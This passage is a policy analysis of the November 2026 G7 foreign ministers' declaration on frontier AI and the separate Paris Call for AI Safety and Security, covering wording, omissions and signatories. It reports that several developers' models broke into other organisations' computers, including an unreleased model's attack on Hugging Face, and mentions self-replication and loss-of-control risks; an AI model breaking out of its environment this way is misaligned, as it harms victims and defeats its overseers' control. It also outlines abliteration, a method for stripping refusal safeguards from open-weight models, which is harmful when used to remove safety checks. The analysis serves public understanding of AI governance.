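Barrot also did not get his new form of coordination in Paris. The ministers promised only further discussion through existing channels. Brazil and South Korea were given a defined part in the G7's new ports network against drug smuggling, but on AI the guests had only a chance to speak. Whether they will have another depends on the next host.

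## What the joint declaration says about AI

The foreign ministers' joint declaration has a section on frontier models, between those on satellite infrastructure and economic security. In it, the ministers acknowledged the models' benefits, listed ways malicious governments and groups could misuse them, and agreed to keep talking. The main sources for its content are a summary by 日本時事新聞, which made its own translation from the official English, and a shorter one by the Turkish news site Haberler. Both paraphrase the text in another language, so they are better evidence of the subjects the ministers raised than of their exact words.

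### Benefits, culprits and dangers

The Japanese summary puts the opportunities for science and the economy before the risks. The G7 (2023) leaders used the same order in October 2023, when Joe Biden was president, stressing the "innovative opportunities and transformative potential" of advanced AI before recognizing a need to manage its risks. The order therefore need not reflect Washington's innovation-first view. Neither summary contains the phrase "innovation first" or the word "superintelligence", both of which Rubio had used when he arrived.

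The ministers then addressed malicious state and non-state actors, which call for different defences. A criminal gang usually depends on someone else's model, so the developer can hinder it with safeguards, monitoring and account bans. A hostile state can train its own model or adapt an open-weight one, and an American company's safeguards do little to prevent that. Governments have to deter attacks by such a state as they would any other attack.

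The dangers listed in the declaration are cyberattacks, crime, and the use of AI to acquire or strengthen chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive capabilities. The phrase "acquire or strengthen" covers both groups that start with nothing and governments that already have a weapons programme. The foreign ministers added crime, nuclear weapons and explosives to a shorter list that the G7's digital ministers had used in May and October.

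Some of these additions are more worrying than others. The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, and no chatbot can supply either, though a state with a programme might use AI in its design work. Ordinary explosives are much easier to get, so a little help could matter to a lone attacker, but the damage would be far smaller. Biological weapons are probably the most serious case, because a lack of knowledge and laboratory skill holds people back more than a lack of materials does. The declaration covers all five in a single phrase, so it does not indicate which the ministers feared most.

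Haberler also reports that the ministers stressed stronger security in the governance of AI, which the Japanese summary doesn't mention. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, emphasized the same point in its headline, *G7 dışişleri bakanlarından yapay zeka teknolojilerinde güvenlik vurgusu*. Both headlines use the word *güvenlik*, which can mean either "security" or "safety". In English-language AI policy, security usually means protection against people who attack or misuse a system, while safety also covers accidents and models that misbehave by themselves. The digital ministers had avoided the word "safety" in May. The Turkish headlines don't show which word the foreign ministers used, but every example in the two summaries is deliberate misuse, which suggests the narrower meaning, security.

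### The Hiroshima AI Process as the channel

日本時事新聞 names only the Hiroshima AI Process as a forum for further discussion, although its wording leaves room for others. The process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* says the code calls for developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The listed risks include bias, disinformation, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves or train other models, and lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "including for non-state actors".

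The G7 had already named most of the dangers raised in Paris three years earlier, along with some that neither summary of the Paris text mentions. The most striking is self-replication, because a model that copies itself to computers its operators do not control would be hard to shut down. The code also asks developers to use independent external testing and to share information about incidents. The foreign ministers therefore sent the subject to a process that covers more than their own passage does.

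But the code is addressed to companies, which decide whether to follow it and describe their own practices in reports that the OECD publishes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all took part in the first round of reporting, in 2025, and models from all three broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. The reports may still be useful because they let outsiders compare what companies promise, but they are no substitute for someone checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet.

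The channel was also familiar. In May the digital ministers had reaffirmed their support for the process and its reporting framework as a way to coordinate risk assessment, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection, and child online safety*. Using it again avoids duplication and keeps the G7's AI work in one place. Japan also runs a Friends Group for countries outside the G7, which goes a small way towards the wider participation that Egypt's minister had requested.

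Foreign ministries gain less from continued discussion in the Hiroshima process, because digital ministries and the OECD do most of the work there. Neither summary describes a task that a foreign ministry would take on. Barrot had called for coordination that included foreign ministers, but the discussion could continue almost without them.

### What the verbs commit ministers to

The ministers wrote most of the declaration in the past tense, as a record of what they did at the meeting. Diplomats choose the verbs in such texts carefully because each verb determines what other governments can later hold theirs to. The British foreign ministry's copy has examples in its passages on Ukraine and Iran.

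"Discussed" is the weakest verb. According to the FCDO text, the ministers "discussed increasing pressure on Russia's war economy, including through sanctions". A government that imposes no new sanctions has not broken its word, because it only said it had discussed them.

When ministers "reaffirm" something, they repeat an existing position. The ministers "reaffirmed the commitment of our leaders to closely coordinate on sanctions against Russia". This creates no new duty, but it can still be news if people doubted that one of the governments held that position. That is why an American signature under "unwavering support" for Ukraine mattered to the Europeans.

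"Committed" refers to future behaviour, and the promise is sometimes weaker than the word suggests. The ministers "committed to continuing our coordination" to limit the Iranian regime's ability to cause instability, but only if diplomacy with Iran fails. The promise contains no sum or date, and mostly extends what they were already doing. "Decided" is firmer. The ministers decided to step up their financial and material support for Ukraine's energy system through the winter, and by spring anyone will be able to check whether they did.

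Some of the declaration's verbs let ministers come close to a position without adopting it. They "acknowledged the need" to meet Ukraine's financing needs for 2027 and beyond, which leaves open who will pay. They "recognized the United Kingdom's attribution" of Iranian involvement in an incident at RAF Fairford, an air base in England, but did not themselves say that Iran was responsible. Similar wording could be useful after an AI-assisted attack, when one government has seen the evidence and the others have to decide how far to trust it.

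In the Japanese summary of the section on frontier models, the ministers acknowledge opportunities, point out risks and continue discussions. If the English text uses similar verbs, the section commits governments only to further discussions. Each government could still decide whether to license models and whether to share its test results.

Single words don't deserve too much weight, though. The British copy refers to negotiations on the future security "of Europe", while the German Federal Foreign Office's copy has "in Europe". Lawyers would have to settle such a discrepancy in a treaty, but it hardly matters in a political declaration.

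### Comparison with Ukraine, Iran and satellites

The Ukraine passage has seven paragraphs and about 450 words, and the Iran passage has four paragraphs and about 400 words. The AI passage is probably much shorter. 日本時事新聞 gives AI two sentences and Ukraine four paragraphs, although a newspaper's use of space also depends on its readers' interests.

The ministers went into more detail on Ukraine and Iran than either summary of the AI section does on AI. On Ukraine, they named the countries that help Russia, the equipment Kyiv needs, and the businesses they want to put under pressure, such as insurers and oil traders that serve Russia's "shadow fleet", the ships it uses to get round sanctions. On Iran, they made specific demands, including an end to attacks on civilian ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Neither AI summary names a country, company, model or incident.

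This is partly because the G7 has had years to agree on Ukraine and Iran. The passages on those countries also concern governments whose behaviour the G7 wants to change. G7 members themselves are building and selling frontier AI, mostly in the United States, so a specific demand about AI would often fall on one of the seven governments or its companies.

The less prominent sections are a fairer comparison because they also deal with technical subjects. 日本時事新聞 reports that the ministers said satellite ground stations, control centres, and the networks and power supplies behind them needed to be more resilient. They encouraged cooperation on sharing incident information and on recovery exercises, because undersea, satellite and land networks depend on one another. On undersea cables, they called for work with industry to make repair ships and spare parts easier to obtain.

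| Part of the declaration | Firmest step | How an outsider could check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine's energy system | More financial and material support through the winter | Compare aid figures in the spring |
| Iran | Continued coordination to constrain the regime if diplomacy fails | Look for joint measures after a breakdown in talks |
| Ports | A network against drug smuggling, with Brazil and South Korea | See whether the network meets and what it does |
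| Satellites | Encouragement to share incident information and hold recovery exercises | Ask whether exercises have taken place |
| Frontier models | Further discussion through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels | See whether the discussions continue |

The summary of the satellite section includes exchanging information and rehearsing responses to incidents. A practical AI passage might have included similar measures, since governments could take them without a new treaty or regulator. In October the digital ministers had discussed sharing information about AI incidents, and the finance ministers were planning exercises of their own, so it is a little surprising that the summaries of the AI section mention neither idea.

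There is one practical reason for the difference. When a satellite network fails, its customers notice at once, and the operator usually wants help. An AI developer may be the only one who knows its model got into someone else's computers, and it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Sharing information about AI incidents therefore requires agreement on what companies must report, which is harder to negotiate.

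### What changed since Niagara

In Paris, the G7 foreign ministers held a session on AI with guests and included a section on it in their declaration. They had met a year earlier in Canada's Niagara region, on 11 and 12 November 2025, with Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Mexico, South Korea, South Africa and Ukraine as guests. The German Federal Foreign Office copy of the Niagara statement does not list AI among the subjects they discussed.

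The declaration changes the foreign ministers' agenda more than the G7's thinking. The 2023 code already covered hacking and weapons, and the digital ministers returned to both in May 2026. In Paris, the foreign ministers, who handle sanctions, arms control and relations with hostile states, agreed that frontier models are part of their work too. That could make it easier for a foreign ministry to ask for staff who understand AI, or to raise a suspected AI attack with its allies. The ministers left such practical steps to each government.

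The AI passage relies on a process that digital ministries already had, whereas critical minerals have an organisation that officials can expand from one presidency to the next. The G7 set up an alliance on producing these minerals under Canada's presidency in 2025. 日本時事新聞 reports that in Paris the ministers welcomed the expansion of that alliance's successor, the G7 critical minerals resilience and production alliance. They also confirmed the importance of a platform for coordinating their responses to economic coercion, meaning the use of trade or supplies to put pressure on another country.

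The G7 ministers wrote at Niagara that they had "committed to take up these issues at a future G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting", referring to conflict, displacement and irregular migration. The Paris declaration has a section on forced displacement, so they seem to have kept at least part of that promise. The Niagara wording was better than the Paris passage on AI in one respect, because it named the foreign ministers' own meeting as the place to take up the subject again.

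### Subjects missing from the passage

Neither summary mentions loss of control, although the French chair's statement three weeks earlier had referred to unintended behaviour that could lead to it. A passage about malicious actors is a poor description of the break-ins that American developers disclosed over the summer, because no malicious actor had set out to attack the victims. Foreign ministers may have considered accidents the digital ministers' responsibility, even though a victim abroad could mistake one for an attack.

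Tech Policy Press' *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, an article about the 2025 summit in Canada, set out four security problems for the G7: the theft of model weights, attacks on data centres, the use of AI to develop or misuse weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. Only the weapons problem clearly appears in the summaries of the Paris text. The omission of theft is odd in a document about malicious states, because a state that steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and restricting access later will not get the weights back.

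Independent evaluation is also absent from both summaries. The Hiroshima code calls for external testing by companies, but a government can support the code without giving any outside body the right to examine a model. The G7 members already have institutes that could do this work. A promise to share their results, even in confidence, would have required little compared with setting up a new organisation. The Paris Call, which governments and companies signed on the first day of the meeting, contains more detailed pledges, but it does not bind the United States.

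The lack of binding limits is less surprising, because the G7 cannot make law. Its ministers can reaffirm existing law, as they did when they promised to carry out the Security Council's sanctions on Iran, but no comparable resolution requires a developer to test or contain a frontier model. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, does bear on the weapons part of the passage. It requires every state to have effective laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The ministers could have asked what that duty means for a government whose companies release highly capable models, but there is no sign in either summary that they did.

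The declaration also does not mention military AI, even though Germany had expected the session with guests to cover the effects of AI on peace and security. The ministers described how hostile states and groups might misuse AI, but not their own armed forces' use of it to choose targets or guide drones, which raises different questions about human judgement and responsibility. They may have left the subject out of a short passage because governments already discuss autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva.

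The AI section doesn't name China either. According to 日本時事新聞, the declaration names China only twice, for supplying Russia with weapons, military training and components, and for its increasingly assertive activity east of Taiwan. The term "state actors" could include China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In another section, the ministers repeated their concern about North Korea's cybercrime and theft of crypto assets. Leaving the culprits unnamed was arguably sensible while Washington was talking to Beijing about guardrails. It also meant the ministers avoided the question of China's open-weight models, which users can run where the developer can't monitor them.

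The summaries also contain nothing about allies' access to American models, the dispute that had dominated Évian. In the section on economic security, the ministers called for less strategic dependence and more diverse supply chains, but they were writing about critical minerals, where the supplier they worry about is outside the G7. Much the same argument applies to a European hospital or bank that relies on an American model, though it would have been awkward to make in a text that Rubio had to approve.

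### Signs of a compromise

The passage seems easy for seven governments with different views to accept. It mentions AI's benefits, which suits those that want faster development, and its dangers, which suits those that want more coordination, and it leaves the next step to a Japanese-led process. This balance does not show whether any government made concessions.

The best evidence of a disagreement is Politico's report, from the week before the meeting, that the United States had rejected a French proposal for a joint G7 group on AI risks. No such group appears in the summaries of the declaration. That fits the report, but it does not show that France traded the group for something else in the text. The digital ministers had favoured existing bodies in October, so other governments may also have been content with those bodies.

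The ministers may have chosen the process that Japan founded because the digital ministers had already endorsed it in May. A drafter looking for language that all seven countries had accepted would have found it in that endorsement. Japan had an interest in the result, but any claim that it influenced the choice is also speculation.

### Press coverage and the weeks after the meeting

Newspapers gave the AI passage very different amounts of attention. Haberler and Anadolu Ajansı ran headlines about it alone. 日本時事新聞 led with China's support for Russia, the waters near Taiwan and North Korea's abductions of Japanese citizens, and mentioned AI near the end, alongside undersea cables and satellites. That order is closer to the declaration's. It also reflects domestic interest in the abductions, which the ministers had urged North Korea to resolve immediately.

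Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, eight days after France published the declaration, was probably the first prominent occasion when a G7 leader returned to the subject. Trump again opposed global rules on AI. This did not contradict the summaries of the Paris text, because the ministers had agreed to discuss the risks but had not agreed that rules were the answer.

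## The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security

On 9 November, while the G7 foreign ministers were meeting elsewhere in Paris, President Macron held a meeting on AI at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including heads of government, company executives and researchers. Nine countries and a group of companies signed the resulting declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is voluntary. It is not a G7 text. Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom signed it, but the United States, Germany and Italy did not. The other five signatory countries are outside the G7.

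### The meeting at the Élysée

The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, along with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and representatives of the UN and the OECD. The heads of seven AI companies and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also took part. The Élysée presented the meeting as a follow-up to the leaders' lunch at Évian in June. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) had described it more modestly, as a meeting of practitioners, researchers and people from industry.

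Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft joined by video, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined what his office described as a call.

Macron then announced three priorities on X: independent and public assessment of the risks of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and accountability for developers. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* quotes much of the post in English. In the French original, Macron wrote that he had obtained commitments from everyone. This overstated the agreement, because Bessent had taken part and the United States did not sign.

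Barrot, Macron's foreign minister, needed all seven G7 governments to agree to the ministers' declaration, whereas a government that disliked the Paris Call could decline to sign it. Macron could therefore ask for more, at the risk of losing signatures. His text covers loss of control, independent evaluation and incident reporting, none of which appears in the summaries of the declaration.

### A common framework for evaluating models

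The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In its first commitment, governments, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing two kinds of risk they pose. The first is dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The second, which includes loss of control, comes from models that act more autonomously or in ways their developers don't intend.

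One developer's test results are currently hard to compare with another's. Suppose two companies each test whether a new model can break into a server. One switches off the safeguards and gives the model a hundred attempts, while the other leaves them on and allows a single attempt. The second company will probably report a lower score even if its model is just as dangerous. Common methods would require both companies to run the test the same way, or at least publish the conditions.

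The signatories plan to do this by "building on existing frameworks", which saves time but also lets a developer argue that its own framework already fits. They did not set a deadline or name a body to write the common version. They gave a role to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies that the G7's digital ministers had also mentioned in October. The network could help share methods and results with countries in different regions, which matters to a signatory like Sierra Leone that is unlikely to test frontier models itself. The United States did not sign, but it hosted the network's first meeting in 2024, when the network had a different name, so American government testers might still contribute through it.

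The signatories also agree to publish "the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations" in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. It could hold test results, benchmarking tools and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. There is good reason to withhold some findings, since a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen would help others trying to do the same. But the signatories do not define "non-sensitive" or specify who decides which findings qualify. A company could call a result sensitive because publishing it just before a product launch would be embarrassing.

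### Responsibility, outside testing and shutdown

The declaration's firmest sentence is in its second commitment, where the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" throughout a model's life, overseen by national authorities and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation".

These standards count only if a competent national authority has established or recognized them. If a government has set none, its companies have nothing to comply with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based in the United States, which has no binding federal safety standard for frontier models. They have to follow European law on the models they offer in the European Union, and would have to follow a British law if Britain passed one, but that was already true before they signed.

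A later sentence, which applies only to developers, weakens the promise of outside evaluation. Developers commit unconditionally to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, but they will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

Proportionality is reasonable, because a small translation model doesn't need a month of study by outside experts. The reference to existing practices is a bigger problem. A developer that already gives outside testers early access is promising to continue, but one that gives them almost nothing can also claim to be following its existing practice. The signatories also left open who chooses the evaluators, how long they get and whether they can publish their findings. The limits on METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face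 attack showed how much these details matter.

Developers also commit to fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, "including during training and internal use". This is one of the most useful pledges in the text because it covers unreleased models like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. It applies only to operations the developer controls, since no company can switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded or stolen.

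Developers may also choose not to stop a model even when they have a way to do so. The OpenAI staff who saw the alarm of 27 June let the test continue. The Paris Call contains no rule about when a developer must stop a model.

The wording on companies' internal governance is softer. Developers "recognize the importance" of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring for new capabilities, internal red-teaming, and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They are "committed to working on" a clear governance structure with enough resources and independent oversight, so a company could spend years working on one without breaking the commitment.

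Governments only "recognize the need" for laws that make clear who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage, including damage across borders. If an American company's test destroyed a French hospital's records, the hospital would want to know which courts could hear its case and whether it had to prove negligence. The signatories leave these questions to future laws, which they want to both protect victims and give AI companies legal certainty. Those aims could easily conflict, because a low cap on damages would give companies the most certainty.

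### The passage on open-weight models

The developers "acknowledge" the risk that people will remove or bypass a model's safeguards, and they mention abliteration, a technique that works on open-weight models. The user runs the model on requests it refuses and on harmless requests it answers, and compares the model's internal activity in the two cases to find a pattern associated with refusal. The user then edits the model's parameters so that it can no longer produce that pattern. The edited model keeps most of its abilities but rarely refuses anything. Abliteration takes far less computing power than training a model, and the original developer cannot undo it.

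In the same sentence, the developers stress the importance of addressing this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety. Several signatories have a direct interest in those benefits. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs publish open-weight models, and Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing them. Open-weight models also have safety uses, as when Hugging Face relied on one to analyse the July attack.

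The developers make no promise to address abliteration, and it is hard to see how they could have without restricting open-weight releases. They could test how dangerous a model becomes after someone strips its safeguards, and publish the weights only if the result is acceptable. This seems fair to ask for the most capable models, because a developer cannot recall downloaded weights. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and no Chinese developer signed. A strict rule would have bound Mistral AI but not its strongest competitors.

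### Incident reports and whistleblowers

In the third commitment, all signatories pledge information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. They call rapid alert systems essential to stop failures from spreading, and want to base them on existing arrangements, such as those for responding to cyberattacks.

The next paragraph is worded more cautiously. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and failures of AI control. Companies and governments could share this information among themselves or with each other. It would include "material precursor signals of serious harm", meaning warning signs that appear before anyone gets hurt. Under a good definition, these might include the message board activity that an OpenAI team noticed in late May. The Paris Call contains no such definition, no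 deadline for reports and no penalty for failing to report.

The signatories also see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", which commits them to very little. The Paris Call did not need American approval, unlike the G7 group that Washington had reportedly rejected, so American opposition was probably not the only obstacle to a stronger commitment. Some governments, however, may have seen little point in a mechanism without the country where most of the developers are based.

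The pledge on whistleblowers is firmer. Governments commit to open secure, confidential channels for employees and others with good grounds to worry about systemic risks, and to protect them from "legal or professional retaliation". An insider may be the only person outside management who knows that a company has ignored a warning, so these measures could make incident reporting work even when the company would rather keep quiet.

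The protection depends on where a person works. An OpenAI engineer in San Francisco could send a warning to Paris, but French law would not stop her American employer from firing her. Governments made the pledge, and it applies whether or not the employer signed. Because Britain signed, staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters should get a protected channel even though Google did not sign.

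### Which countries and companies signed

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) and Stanciuc give the same six. But according to a note on the Canadian page, the declaration remained open to endorsements and the list was still changing. The Dutch government's version of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

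Nine countries is the better figure, because the Élysée's communiqué names eight countries whose leaders joined Macron, and those eight plus France are the nine on the Dutch list.

The Canadian and Dutch company lists differ by one name. Both include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Only the Canadian list includes Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the meeting. Sakana may have withdrawn, or the Dutch may have left it out by mistake. The Dutch list also omits the four civil society signatories on the Canadian list: Bengio's organisation LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French research institute on international relations.

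| G7 member | Signed the Paris Call | Companies based there that signed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Yes | Cohere |
| France | Yes | Mistral AI |
| Germany | No | Black Forest Labs |
| Italy | No | Domyn |
| Japan | Yes | Sakana AI, on the Canadian list only |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Synthesia |
| United States | No, though Bessent took part | Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The European Union is on neither list. Germany and Italy do not seem to have explained their absence, and the Élysée does not name them among the participants. Their foreign ministers were in Paris that day for the G7 meeting, and a company from each country signed the text, so their absence is weak evidence that they opposed it.

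The declaration's signatories describe the opportunities and risks of frontier models as "inherently global". In October the French chair's statement had attributed a very similar view to France alone, which suggested that another G7 member might have objected. If one did, it was more likely the United States, Germany or Italy, because Britain, Canada and Japan have now signed the declaration.

The copies also differ by an important word. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification as areas where the participants wanted immediate results. The Dutch copy matches it, but the Canadian copy lacks "verification", probably because it reproduces a slightly earlier draft. In arms control, verification means checking that the other parties are keeping their promises, often with inspectors. Even in the French and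 Dutch copies, the word appears only in the account of the discussions, and none of the three commitments creates a way to verify anything.

### The absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta

The United States has not published a reason for staying out, but at the UN in September Trump rejected global control of AI. His administration could dislike several parts of the Paris Call, including its reference to the need for "a clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework".

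The American refusal to sign the AI Action Summit's declaration in February 2025 also offers a clue. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The new text does not mention diversity or the environment, so only the complaint about multilateralism still clearly applies. Britain also refused to sign in 2025, partly over national security, but it signed the new declaration, which deals with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

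Bessent's participation shows that the administration was willing to discuss the subject with allies and companies, but not that he agreed with anything in the text. Sending the treasury secretary made some sense, since he had handled Amazon's warning about Anthropic's model in June and had been at Évian.

China signed the 2025 declaration but not this one. Stanciuc also notes that Google and Meta are missing but gives no reason, and neither the companies nor Beijing seem to have given one publicly. The Élysée does not list any of the three as participants, so they may not have helped draft the text. Google's absence is the more surprising because Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, attended the Évian lunch that Macron wanted to follow up.

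Models from four American developers broke into other organisations' computers this year. Two of those developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the Paris Call, which covers incident reporting, and so has Hugging Face, which suffered the worst of the attacks. The other two, Google and Meta, have not signed, and neither has the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. All three signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so they can't have a fixed objection to voluntary pledges, and they can still sign the Paris Call.

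### CeSIA's criticism and the case for a voluntary text

Stanciuc reports that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a non-profit group, thinks the Paris Call is too weak. Stanciuc also points out that the declaration contains no shared risk limits.

A shared limit would be a line that every developer agrees not to cross. For example, the signatories might have promised to halt work on any model that can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon until outside testers confirm that the safeguards hold. CeSIA helped to organise an international call for such "red lines" in 2025. Under the Seoul commitments, each company promised to set its own threshold for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. The Paris Call refers to those commitments, made two years earlier, as groundwork, but does not turn the separate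 thresholds into a common one.

The lack of limits also weakens the better parts of the declaration. Evaluators can measure a danger, but unless the developers have agreed on how much is too much, each can release its model whatever the result. The shutdown pledge lacks an agreed limit too. There is no enforcement either, because the signatories did not create a body to receive complaints or a procedure for expelling a member that breaks its word.

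The best argument for the Paris Call is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it although the US government did not. A treaty would take years to negotiate, and the United States would very probably not join. Macron instead got promises directly from the companies. Stricter terms might have driven them away, especially since Google and Meta had promised nothing. A developer that delays a release for outside testing loses customers to a rival that does not, and a binding limit would increase that loss.

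Voluntary promises can also have some force. Employees can quote them to their managers, and journalists and investors can ask whether the company has kept them. American consumer law forbids companies to mislead the public about their products, so a false promise carries some legal risk. After Seoul, many signatory companies published frameworks for managing severe risks. California law later required the largest developers to publish such frameworks.

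Macron has some reason to hope that more governments will join. In November 2018 he launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which companies could also sign. The United States did not join until three years later, after a change of president.

CeSIA is right about the text, and the case for signing it anyway depends on what the signatories do next. As of early December, they do not seem to have announced a common framework, a public repository or an alert system, though four weeks is a short time to build any of these. But the declaration sets no deadlines, so nobody will be able to point to a date by which the signatories should have acted.

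### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain, which takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, is making the clearest attempt to take the same ideas further. At the UN General Assembly in September, Burnham said he would put AI at the centre of the British presidency and work towards a common set of global principles and standards, as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported from news agencies. Trump rejected global control of AI there the same day. The standards would secure the transparency and access that governments need to prepare. Access mattered to Britain that month because it was in a dispute with the White House over early testing.

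Burnham repeated the plan to Macron's meeting on 9 November. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) records that he offered the institute's expertise and promised to advance work on international AI standards. He also talked about how AI could help treat cancer and dementia. The account does not mention the Paris Call, which Britain had signed by the next day.

In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Liberal Democrat MP Victoria Collins asked whether the G20 plan would cover the security of AI models, their use in cyberattacks, and the protection of critical infrastructure. Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, replied on 27 November that Britain wanted to cooperate on both opportunities and risks. He did not address any of her three examples, and said the full priorities would follow the G20's Miami summit, which the United States is hosting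 in December.

Three days later, Burnham said that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The Paris Call also includes the last two. Britain is also planning new cybersecurity reviews and legislation at home. A British law could strengthen the Paris Call more than another declaration would, because the promise of strict compliance has force only where a national authority has set standards.

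Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, expects 2027 to be hugely important for AI regulation. But progress is difficult in the G20, which normally works by consensus and includes China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Only four of its 19 member countries have signed the Paris Call. The White House had opposed global governance of AI throughout the autumn, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) noted in October.

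On 4 December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) relayed a Politico report on the obstacles. Burnham has to reconcile American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies over four basic principles of oversight, along with facing internal disagreements and a tight timetable. The Greek headline calls the project a "coalition of the willing", which usually means a group of countries going ahead without the rest. If Britain settled for that, it would probably lose China or the United States, and the result would look much like the Paris Call. A pact that both could accept might have to drop the independent checks.
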